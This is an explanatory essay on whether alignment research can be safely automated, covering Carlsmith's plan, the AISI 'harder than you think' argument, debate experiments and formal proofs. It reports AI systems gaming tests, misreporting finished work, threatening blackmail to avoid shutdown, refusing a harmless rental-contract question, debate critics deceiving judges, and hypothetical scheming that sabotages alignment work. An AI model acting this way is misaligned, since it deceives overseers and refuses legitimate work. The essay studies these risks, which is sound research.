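In the first stage, AI would take over empirical alignment research. Besides raising scores, it would have to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret the results, while people, with AI help, judged its work much as scientists judge one another's. The 2026 experiments on weak-to-strong supervision and the ten alignment failures relied on scores, so they show much more about Carlsmith's first kind of research than about normal science.

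In the second stage, researchers use this cheap and plentiful empirical work to test different ways of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith suggests several experiments.

One approach is for researchers to write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and find people who can't spot them unaided. Those participants then try again with AI help, such as a debate. Because the researchers know where the mistakes are, they can count how many the participants find. They would also need to include sound arguments, since people who became suspicious of everything would catch every planted mistake.

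Another test is to keep recent discoveries in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well, then work with the AI to see whether they arrive at the same results. If they do, the method has let people get expert work from an AI in a field where they are not experts. The same test could use specialised parts of cryptography or mathematics.

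Predictions about the future are harder to test, but researchers can ask an AI to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. To test longer forecasts, they could train an AI only on older material, though this would cost much more. Carlsmith also suggests building a simulated society, asking an AI to predict what will happen in it or which policy will work best, and then running the simulation to check.

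Each of these experiments provides an answer key by replacing the real question with a similar one. Experimenters can plant only mistakes they have thought of, and the most dangerous mistake in an alignment strategy may be one that nobody has thought of. A simulated society is much simpler than a real one. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy and forecasting than in technical fields, and that researchers may have to hope that lessons from the technical fields carry over. He also thinks the AI could invent better experiments than his, since proposing a test that people can run is empirical research.

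On this plan, a better understanding of AI behaviour would help researchers judge untestable ideas indirectly. If an AI had correctly judged hundreds of arguments with known answers, and researchers had found no sign that it was misleading them, they would have some reason to trust its opinion of an argument they couldn't assess themselves. How much they should trust it depends on how closely the new argument resembles the earlier ones.

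### Reports that nothing is missing

The commenter who raised the neurotransmitter example thought that even the testable part of conceptual work was harder to automate than Carlsmith assumed. If a researcher asks an AI whether a paper lacks some important idea and the AI names one, the researcher can usually check whether it is right, but if the AI says the paper looks good, the researcher can't confirm that nothing is missing. The commenter reported that language models already sometimes praise an idea without mentioning that it rests on a basic confusion. The same problem affects training, because a company can reward an AI for every useful insight it offers but can't easily penalise it for missing insights it should have had.

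Carlsmith replied that other fields face a similar problem, at least if the AI isn't deliberately hiding what it knows. A company that asks an AI for more efficient language model designs can test each one, but it can't know whether the AI has overlooked a better one. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and he didn't think this was one. The commenter roughly agreed with the comparison, but thought it left open a large question about which methods would ever make AI good at such work. If those methods are very different from today's, the resulting AI may also differ from language models in ways that disrupt the rest of the plan.

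The comparison also leaves out the consequences of a mistake. A company that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency, but if an AI overlooks a serious flaw in the case for releasing a dangerous system, people may release that system. A third participant proposed more modest standards, for instance that the AI should not miss important considerations much more often than human researchers do. Meeting such standards would make the AI a useful colleague but would not show that a safety case is complete.

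A version of the planted-error experiment could measure part of the problem: researchers could remove an important point from a good paper and test whether the AI notices. Suppose half of all papers lack something important, and the AI notices in 80% of those cases and never raises a false alarm. When it reports that nothing is missing, there is about a 17% chance that something is. But if real omissions are harder to notice than planted ones, and the AI catches only 20% of them, that chance is 44%. The experiment would measure only how often the AI catches planted omissions, so the rate for real ones would remain unknown.

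### How much conceptual work the first stage needs

The plan would be circular if people needed AI to do a great deal of conceptual research before they could trust AI with conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks they probably don't. He assumes people will need much more conceptual work to reach a safe superintelligence, and a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, repeats that success at alignment may require lots of it. But he is "cautiously optimistic" that building an alignment MVP mainly needs a very large amount of the empirical research people are already doing, and no major conceptual advance that experiments can't check.

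He compares this with physics, where people may be able to build an AI that can do physics without first making many discoveries in the field. Similarly, they may not need to make much progress in ethics to build an AI that thinks about ethics as well as they do. He also doubts that engineers needed much untestable theory to learn how to build rockets and nuclear reactors.

The case for trusting the alignment MVP is an exception, because it requires an overall safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that this assessment is partly conceptual, but notes that engineers make similar ones for aircraft and nuclear power. He thinks the question is whether people can do enough of this work themselves or would need a lot of help from AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is more pessimistic, and argues that automating alignment research step by step based on such safety cases could end in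 catastrophe.

Another commenter suspected that the plan was unclear about which work has to happen before the alignment MVP exists and which can wait until after. Carlsmith defines the MVP as an AI that does every task in alignment research, but elsewhere suggests that it could stick to limited, short-term tasks, which might make it safer. The commenter pointed out that an alignment researcher's tasks include making sure that all the pieces add up to a workable plan. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume the more demanding version, an AI that pursues coherent long-term plans and is ready to work without people, and that his argument would change very little.

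This makes the plan clearer but harder to carry out. People would want much stronger evidence to trust an AI that makes its own long-term plans than to trust one that runs a single experiment. If gathering that evidence raises conceptual questions that people can't settle, they will need help with the conceptual work of the second stage before they finish the first. Carlsmith himself says that building an alignment MVP may need serious conceptual advances.

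### Whether commercial pressure will solve the checking problem

Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that people outside alignment research also need to judge AI's work. A drug company that uses AI to look for cancer treatments has to tell good research from bad. AI companies have the same problem in capabilities research, where models already cheat on coding tasks. Since better checking is worth a lot of money, he expects companies to put great effort into it, and alignment researchers could use what they develop. Until then, poor checking may also slow capabilities research.

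He thinks this offers limited comfort, partly because mistakes in alignment may do much more harm. A faulty idea in capabilities research usually leads to a failed training run, and the team tries again. The solutions may also come too late. AI companies could automate capabilities research long before anyone automates biology. Or they could train AI on scored tasks until it could do unscored ones too, in which case the first AI able to do alignment research might be far more powerful and more dangerous. And even if companies learn to judge research in biology, conceptual research on alignment may remain harder to judge.

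One commenter doubted that businesses needed to solve the problem. An owner could give an AI $100,000 and promise to reward it once the owner has withdrawn $1 billion from the same account and spent a year checking for illegal or dishonest conduct. The owner would need good lawyers and accountants, but wouldn't have to understand the AI's business decisions. There is no such test for alignment, because the most important failure is the AI taking control, and by then it is too late to withhold the reward.

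Carlsmith argued in the essay that results like these are too slow and too rare to train an AI on easily. The commenter answered that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings, so an AI that can plan over long periods might not need such practice either. If that is right, companies could make enormous profits from AI without learning to judge research well. But as long as they need quicker feedback to build such an AI, they have a reason to improve their methods of checking.

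Another commenter suggested that capabilities research may be easier to automate by its nature. Its success eventually shows up in easily measured things, such as revenue or the production of chips and electricity, and people can recover from its failures. In alignment, people have only their own fallible judgement to go by. If so, work on automating alignment will not remove the difference. The people who worry least will press ahead as fast as they can, and only laws or social pressure could stop them.

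Carlsmith basically agreed. He thought it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, and extremely important to slow capabilities research down even if people manage to automate both. The plan therefore doesn't replace slowing down, since an AI could do excellent alignment research and still produce it too late. Carlsmith added that companies may fail for more ordinary reasons, such as giving the work too little computing power or too few staff. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of good work to train AIs on.

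The comparison with other sciences fails if the AI is scheming, by which Carlsmith means actively working against people to gain power. Such an AI might do excellent biology and capabilities research while sabotaging its work on alignment. It might also hold back its best ideas, and people wouldn't notice this by checking the ideas it shared. He asks whether Einstein could have deliberately misled physicists, and thinks experiments and mathematics would at least have made that harder. If people ever had to use an AI that might be scheming, he would therefore trust it with experiments and proofs before arguments. He calls even this very dangerous and would look for another plan first. But he thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first AI able to do expert alignment research wouldn't be either.

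### Who decides what to measure

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, published in November by the research organisation Forethought, divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once the aim has been decided. Conceptual research improves people's understanding of the aim, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system better behaved, for example by inspecting its training data or monitoring it during training. He describes empirical research as science and direct alignment work as engineering.

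Cotton-Barratt classes the design of tests and scores as conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments usually do this too and often find it the hardest part. He separates it from the rest of empirical research because AI could easily take over the rest without taking over the design work, and because automating the design work would have different consequences. Conceptual work in general is harder to automate because people lack a reliable signal of whether they are making progress.

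This complicates Carlsmith's order. People have to decide what counts as sycophancy before agents can start work on reducing it, even though this looks like the easiest kind of research once somebody has written the tests. When the agents in the August 2026 study had only one test for prompt injection, they found a method that closed 71% of the gap on that test but did almost nothing, or made matters worse, on two others. Some conceptual work therefore has to come before the experiments and continue alongside them, as agents find the flaws in each measure.

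Cotton-Barratt argues that AI needs largely the same skills to run experiments as to do capabilities research, so AI companies will develop those skills anyway and safety researchers have little reason to hurry them along. He thinks safety researchers should work instead on what the experiments will lack, above all good descriptions of what to measure. He also favours trying to automate conceptual research sooner, despite some risk that it will feed into dangerous technologies. Researchers could collect examples of good conceptual work to train models on, write software that helps existing models reason better, or build tests of conceptual ability for AI developers to aim at. Building those tests is itself conceptual work, so somebody would still have to judge, without a score, whether the tests reward good thinking.

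Carlsmith's plan has no separate place for direct alignment work. In the most ambitious version of this work that Cotton-Barratt imagines, an AI that already cares about being aligned takes part in its own training. It would consider whether each change made it better in the intended sense, even if nobody had yet defined that sense exactly, rather than accept every change that raised a score. This would apply all of the AI's intelligence to the problem. But people would need to be confident that the AI's values were good enough to begin with, which Cotton-Barratt regards as the main danger.

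## The view that AI research can mislead where no safe test exists

Carlsmith's plan depends on people deciding, at some point, that an AI is safe enough to take over more of the research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of AISI argue that the undetected errors they expect in AI research could make this decision badly wrong, even if the research is extensive and carefully checked.

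They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of the current agent work with people on ways to align its successor. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which here means an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. An agent is scheming if it strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the agent after it. The assessment must therefore also cover whether people will be able to judge the successor's research well enough to make the next assessment.

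Bowkis and his co-authors ask how the programme could fail while everyone involved believes it has succeeded. They set aside the possibility that an early agent is scheming and sabotages the work. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since people would at least know that they had failed.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The argument starts from Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. In a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

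Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to write an exact rule for when a picture contains a bus, but people who look at the picture get the answer right. Hard-to-supervise tasks are also fuzzy, but people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. An agent can still learn what graders were looking for if their mistakes are random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, but it will learn any mistake that the graders all make.

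One hard-to-supervise task in alignment is judging how much the available measurements reveal about a very capable AI in real use. Researchers can't safely give such an AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they rely on proxies. They test a model's honesty in invented situations, look inside it for signs of its goals, or train a weaker model to misbehave and check whether their methods detect it.

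Another such task is combining many uncertain results into a single estimate of risk. A third is steering the research as a whole, including judging whether it has left out an important direction.

People do most of this judging while automation is at an early stage, but agents already make many smaller judgements. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Jacob Pfau made this point in a reply to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, which proposed ways to make up for agents' poor research taste. Pfau argued that judgement affects how an agent organises its code, what it plots and which patterns it mentions, so people can't inspect it as a separate step, and checking all of that twice would take too much work.

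At a later stage, agents would also invent the measures. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people had defined the measure, "performance gap recovered", before the agents began to optimise for it. If an agent proposes a flawed measure and nobody notices, every later study that optimises for it will have the same flaw.

### When trying again is too dangerous

Scientists have often recovered from bad judgments. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905. Physics made enormous progress because physicists could keep testing their ideas and discarding the wrong ones. This process has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

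Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is in a worse position than either field, because a developer whose assessment is too optimistic may discover the error only by deploying a misaligned AI. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without causing a disaster, so the argument doesn't require alignment researchers to have worse judgement than physicists.

Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. The most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, but a dangerous drug may kill them. Testing the drug on cells in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on people.

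Griffin compares three ways of training an AI to make money. A developer could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, a real trading account, or a whole company by any legal means. Each is a more direct test than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk. An irresponsible company might still survive several failures of the riskiest test and learn from them. Such tests can also help with vague tasks. A document on company culture is hard to grade by reading it, but its effects may eventually show up in profits. Likewise, a good idea in capabilities research eventually raises a benchmark score.

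The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust its weights. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which Griffin considers a suspect proxy. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay had already drawn a similar contrast between alignment and capabilities research. Griffin adds that much depends on whether alignment has any tasks between these extremes, with tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct.

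Recent experience suggests that ordinary trial and error can reduce misbehaviour, at least in today's models. Leike reports that several models from early 2025 cheated on coding tests, deceived people or were willing to blackmail them to avoid being shut down. Over six months that year, Anthropic's models improved considerably on automated audits. After the company added some training data aimed at misbehaviour by agents, such misbehaviour fell to roughly zero in its tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

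But Leike also says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. Bowkis and his co-authors think that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. The disagreement is about how far these successes will carry over to models whose work people can't follow. One reader of Griffin's note found it reassuring that AI progress has been continuous and that the gaps between releases are shrinking. If that continues, developers will have to extrapolate less at each step but make more assessments.

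### Why mistakes in AI research may be harder to find

Human researchers also miss errors, as they did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot, for several reasons.

One is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's early drafts contain 100 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes every mistake that the reviewers catch, 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones remain. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers would catch only 18% of them, down from 50%. The research has improved, but a review that finds few problems is now less reassuring.

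In 2026, Irving described a similar effect in the game of Go to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. A program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but it also picks up bad habits and loses heavily to a strong player. A research agent trained against a fixed reviewer may similarly learn what persuades that reviewer.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that. Other versions of this mistake may be harder to spot, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and a reviewer may not know which clues to remove.

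Review is also harder because agents can produce far more research than people can, so reviewers may have to hurry. And a method for aligning a superintelligence may depend on concepts or patterns that people can't understand, in which case more time wouldn't help them find any flaws.

There is little evidence for this view. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents can misreport their work when a task is too hard for them. But the developers detected the misconduct, the tasks didn't involve judging safety, and there is no comparison with people under similar pressure. The paper's claim that AI errors will be harder to find is mostly a prediction, because it doesn't cite any experiment comparing how many errors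 reviewers missed when human and AI teams did the same alignment research.

Bowkis and his co-authors suggest experiments that could test this view. One resembles Carlsmith's test with planted mistakes, except that an agent hides the errors in a whole collection of papers. In another, researchers give an agent the notes, code and documents from a project that people have completed, then compare its continuation with what the people did. Hidden errors are a harsh test because the agent makes them on purpose, whereas the paper is about errors that no one intends.

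Some of the paper's reasons apply less when people set the tests in advance and a program scores the results. The agent then can't gain by writing a persuasive report, and it doesn't choose what to measure. The experiments on ten alignment failures worked this way. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to the kind of open-ended research that Bowkis and his co-authors describe.

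### How ten good results can mislead

Even if every study is correct, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do, so if the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that a new model is unsafe and runs ten tests on it. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.45, so a safe model is twice as likely to pass. If the tests are independent, a safe model is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to pass all ten. Ten passes therefore lower the odds that the model is unsafe from 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, to 0.25 / 1,024, which is a probability of about 0.02%.

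Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption, for instance that the model can't tell when people are testing it. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten tests is now

0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰

A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰. Dividing the first figure by this one gives about 0.101, so the odds fall only to 0.25 × 0.101, which is a risk of about 2.5%. That is roughly a hundred times the risk the developer would calculate by treating the tests as independent.

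| Tests passed | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After the first few passes, more tests of the same kind barely reduce the risk, which can't fall below 2.4% however many the model passes. One extra test that is equally good but doesn't rely on the assumption would halve the risk to about 1.2%. Passing is easier if the assumption is false, so the passes raise the probability that it is false, but only from 10% to 12%.

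The result depends heavily on the 10% chance of a shared flaw, which in practice somebody would have to guess. If it were 1%, the risk after ten passes would be about 0.3%. At 30%, it would be 7%. The risk also builds up over a series of agents. If a developer made ten such decisions, each with an independent 2.5% risk of deploying an unsafe model, the chance of deploying at least one would be about 22%.

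Human research has shared flaws too, because researchers learn the same methods and have similar biases. In his reply to Leike, Pfau explains why AI might make this worse. He thinks people can trust human science, even though individual scientists often judge badly, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research in a field, the groups would no longer be independent. Repeating a study many times with the same model would remove its random errors but not the ones that come from its training.

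Researchers can reduce the problem by having a model from a different developer check the work, although the two models may have learned from much of the same text. Safety engineers also draw Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams showing which evidence depends on which. These work for dependencies that people know about, but others may appear suddenly. For instance, if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on this being impossible would fail at once. An agent could make the evidence simpler to combine by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

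A reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared this with the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before the crash of 2008. Analysts had estimated how closely the risks were linked using data from a period when house prices only rose. Their calculations were sound for that period, but investors lost heavily when prices fell. The reader doubted that a better way of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question their choice of evidence.

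### Training on easier tasks

If people can't grade a task reliably, they can train an agent on a related task that they can grade and hope the skill carries over. Suppose researchers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. An agent that predicts them well may have learned something about what makes models honest.

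Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agent can learn only what the existing tests measure. For example, if a test meant to measure honesty measures politeness instead, the agent may learn to predict politeness. The researchers also can't check whether the agent has become better at designing experiments unless they can recognise a good experiment, which was the original difficulty.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more confident that skills will carry over. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he said that companies are repeating what they did with text a few years ago. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-1 on a narrow collection, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and the model did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of internet pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as roughly continuing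 the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies began with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming, and are now adding many other tasks.

Amodei said that models already show "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel. He was almost certain that AI would learn to do these too, but he could imagine it mastering every task that can be checked and only some of the others. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, says he is mostly right but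 adds that models tend to do less well on tasks unlike those they trained on.

Bowkis and his co-authors discuss this argument and think the usual evidence for it is weaker than it looks. That evidence is that models write well, even though writing is a fuzzy task. But people can tell good writing from bad fairly reliably, so companies can train models directly on people's judgments. Progress in writing is therefore weak evidence of progress on tasks where those judgments are systematically wrong.

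Irving's disagreement with Amodei dates from their time at OpenAI. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they sketched it on blackboards there in 2018 or 2019. In Irving's account, Amodei believed that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected a sharp change when models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from beyond that point. Later, at DeepMind, Irving worked on a chatbot called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

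Sparrow dates from about 2022, and a better model might not make that mistake. Irving agreed that models probably generalise better as they become more capable, but didn't want people to rely on this improvement as much as they do. As a recent counterexample, Irving mentioned asking Claude Fable about a rental contract, only for the model to refuse the request as a possible cyberattack.

There is less disagreement about ability than this suggests. Irving also expects AI to become good at fuzzy tasks, perhaps within two or three years. Irving expects this mainly because companies will collect and generate data on more and more of these tasks, so no great leap in generalisation is needed. Irving added that it was hard to find public data on how quickly models are improving at tasks that can't be verified.

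But most of Amodei's examples of unverifiable tasks differ from a safety assessment because they can be checked, and people can survive a bad result. A Mars mission either arrives or fails, and other scientists can try out a new gene-editing tool, though such checks are slow and expensive. If Amodei is right, agents will make fewer errors in their safety assessments, but people would still need some way to know that this had happened before they relied on an assessment.

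### Scalable oversight

The other remedy is scalable oversight, in particular splitting a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily. Bowkis and colleagues find two gaps in this approach.

Some of the parts will still be fuzzy. Suppose researchers train a small model to scheme and then detect its scheming. As one part of the assessment, a judge has to decide how relevant the study is to a much more capable agent that wasn't trained to scheme. Experts may disagree about that, and if the judge gets it wrong, any assessment that relies on the study may be wrong too. Splitting the question is still worthwhile if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they would in alignment research.

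The parts are also hard to recombine. In a debate between two AIs about a logical argument, the critic can defeat the argument by showing that a single step is false. A safety assessment, however, combines many probabilities that depend on one another. In the illustration with ten tests, a judge could examine each test separately, correctly find nothing wrong with any, and still arrive at 0.02% instead of 2.5%. Current methods have no good way of handling this.

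Experiments with people exposed a further weakness in debate. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, had pairs of people argue about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody could point to it. Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

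Experiments with AI debaters have had mixed but encouraging results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, August 2026) describes models that Google DeepMind trained to solve competition mathematics problems. When another language model graded the solutions, the grades kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, because the solver had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge graded highly. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided, accuracy levelled off above the earlier peak, closing about 45% of the gap to a model trained with the correct answers.

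But the critic also learned to fool the judge. It wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic errors. The researchers had to limit the length of its criticisms because accuracy collapsed in early trials without a limit. The limit may also have kept out some valid criticism. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on fuzzy tasks.

In *Research update*, a 2026 report on a similar experiment with a weaker judge, the critic learned an even more deceptive strategy. It agreed with a solution at first, then condemned it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. The report's main results come from one training run per method. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat one-sided advice only if the judge was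 already capable enough.

In all the training experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see when the judge was wrong. To study harder tasks in the same way, Bowkis and his co-authors suggest tests much like Carlsmith's, whose answers experts know but the judges don't. They also want tests with correlated evidence, since the mathematics problems don't cover that.

They also suggest having an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. This would make reviewing easier, but if the original papers all contained the same mistake, new studies that reproduced it would score well.

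### Replies to the argument

The most substantial published reply to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* came from a reader who thought the paper overstated the risk of overconfidence. People usually discount work they delegate to someone they don't fully trust. The reader expected them to notice that some AI research was poor, without knowing which, and to give all of it less weight. They might then change their minds only as much after millions of AI papers as they would after thousands of human ones. The reader thought the main harm would be a great loss of productivity, with people staying closer to what they already believed.

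In the illustration, such people would suspect a shared flaw and wouldn't accept the figure of 0.02%. But they would have to decide how strongly to suspect it, and their answer could reasonably be anywhere from 0.3% to 7%. A company keen to release its model could pick a number near the bottom of that range, and the test results would give anyone little ground to object. The reader did allow for some error of this kind, from people who give too much weight to evidence for what they already think.

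An engineer who tests physical AI systems argued that the set of truly hard tasks is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they left out. This makes part of a vague judgement about safety measurable. The engineer conceded that no such list is ever complete, and that the method doesn't help combine correlated evidence. It also works poorly if the system behaves differently when people are measuring it.

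Another reader questioned the paper's picture of automated research, in which an AI mainly assesses the next AI. Many people hope instead that AI will build a complete theory of alignment from scratch, with new concepts that make later research safe. This reader thought the paper's criticisms wouldn't apply to such work, but they would at least in part, because people would still have to judge whether the new concepts described real AI systems, which is also a fuzzy task.

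Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research. The founders cite the paper's worries and say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AIs aren't scheming. They want to combine experiments with mathematical theory, so that a false result would have to pass two different kinds of check. They expect their theorems to describe only simplified versions of real systems, so even a formally proved result would need to be tested by experiment.

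## Whether machine-checked proofs make theoretical safety work easy to hand over

Resolution's founders hope that theorems can provide a second check on experiments, and in 2026 AI became very good at proving theorems. A computer can also check every step of a proof, which seems to avoid the problem of research that looks convincing but is wrong. But people still have to decide what to prove and whether a proved theorem describes any real AI system.

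### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven. One manuscript presents a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960.

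The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but these three did not. A checker rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, so formalizing these proofs would have exposed the mistake before anyone built on it.

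A month earlier, Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had begun a joint effort to formalize the proof in 2024 and expected it to take years. Claude had a known theorem and strategy to work from, whereas many of OpenAI's manuscripts address questions that nobody had answered.

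Seven specialists in formal proof looked back on the OpenAI release in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a guest post on the Lean blog Xena (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They welcome the prospect of large-scale formalisation of mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

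These results remove one traditional reason to expect theoretical safety research to be hard to automate, namely that proofs are too difficult for AI. A proof checker also gives agents a score that most alignment experiments lack, a definite pass or fail within minutes or hours. An agent can't improve its chances of passing by writing more persuasively.

### What a proof checker checks

Lean checks proofs with a program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether any person can follow it.

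The kernel is software and can contain bugs. Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very good at finding them, and links to two August 2026 investigations of kernel bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four and proved it consistent, under close supervision from the programmer Joachim Breitner. A false proof would now usually have to exploit bugs in several different programs, so the kernel is unlikely to be the weakest point in a formal argument.

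A bigger risk is that the formal statement isn't the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stated for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n of at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

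An expert would spot this quickly, but other statements depend on far more code. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of the code. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list.

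According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom managed to prove it. Mathematicians already believed the classification, and a wrong definition of one of the groups would almost certainly have made the list wrong and therefore impossible to prove. This is a good test of a definition, but it requires knowing in advance which theorems ought to be true, and in agent foundations researchers often don't. If an AI proves that every agent of a certain kind accepts being switched off, researchers can't tell from the proof whether the AI has discovered something about agents or started from a definition that made the result easy.

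Lean code may also prove less than readers assume. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. The code for the Lech paper proves one of the paper's corollaries, and Xena calls that an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves its main result.

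### Proofs about software

The same methods can prove that a program behaves as intended, which matters for AI safety because AI systems run on ordinary software. For example, a developer might want proof that an agent can't escape its isolated environment.

Machine-checked proofs used to take a lot of work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of code. Langley thinks language models could take over most of this work, because once the statement to be proved is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as one exists.

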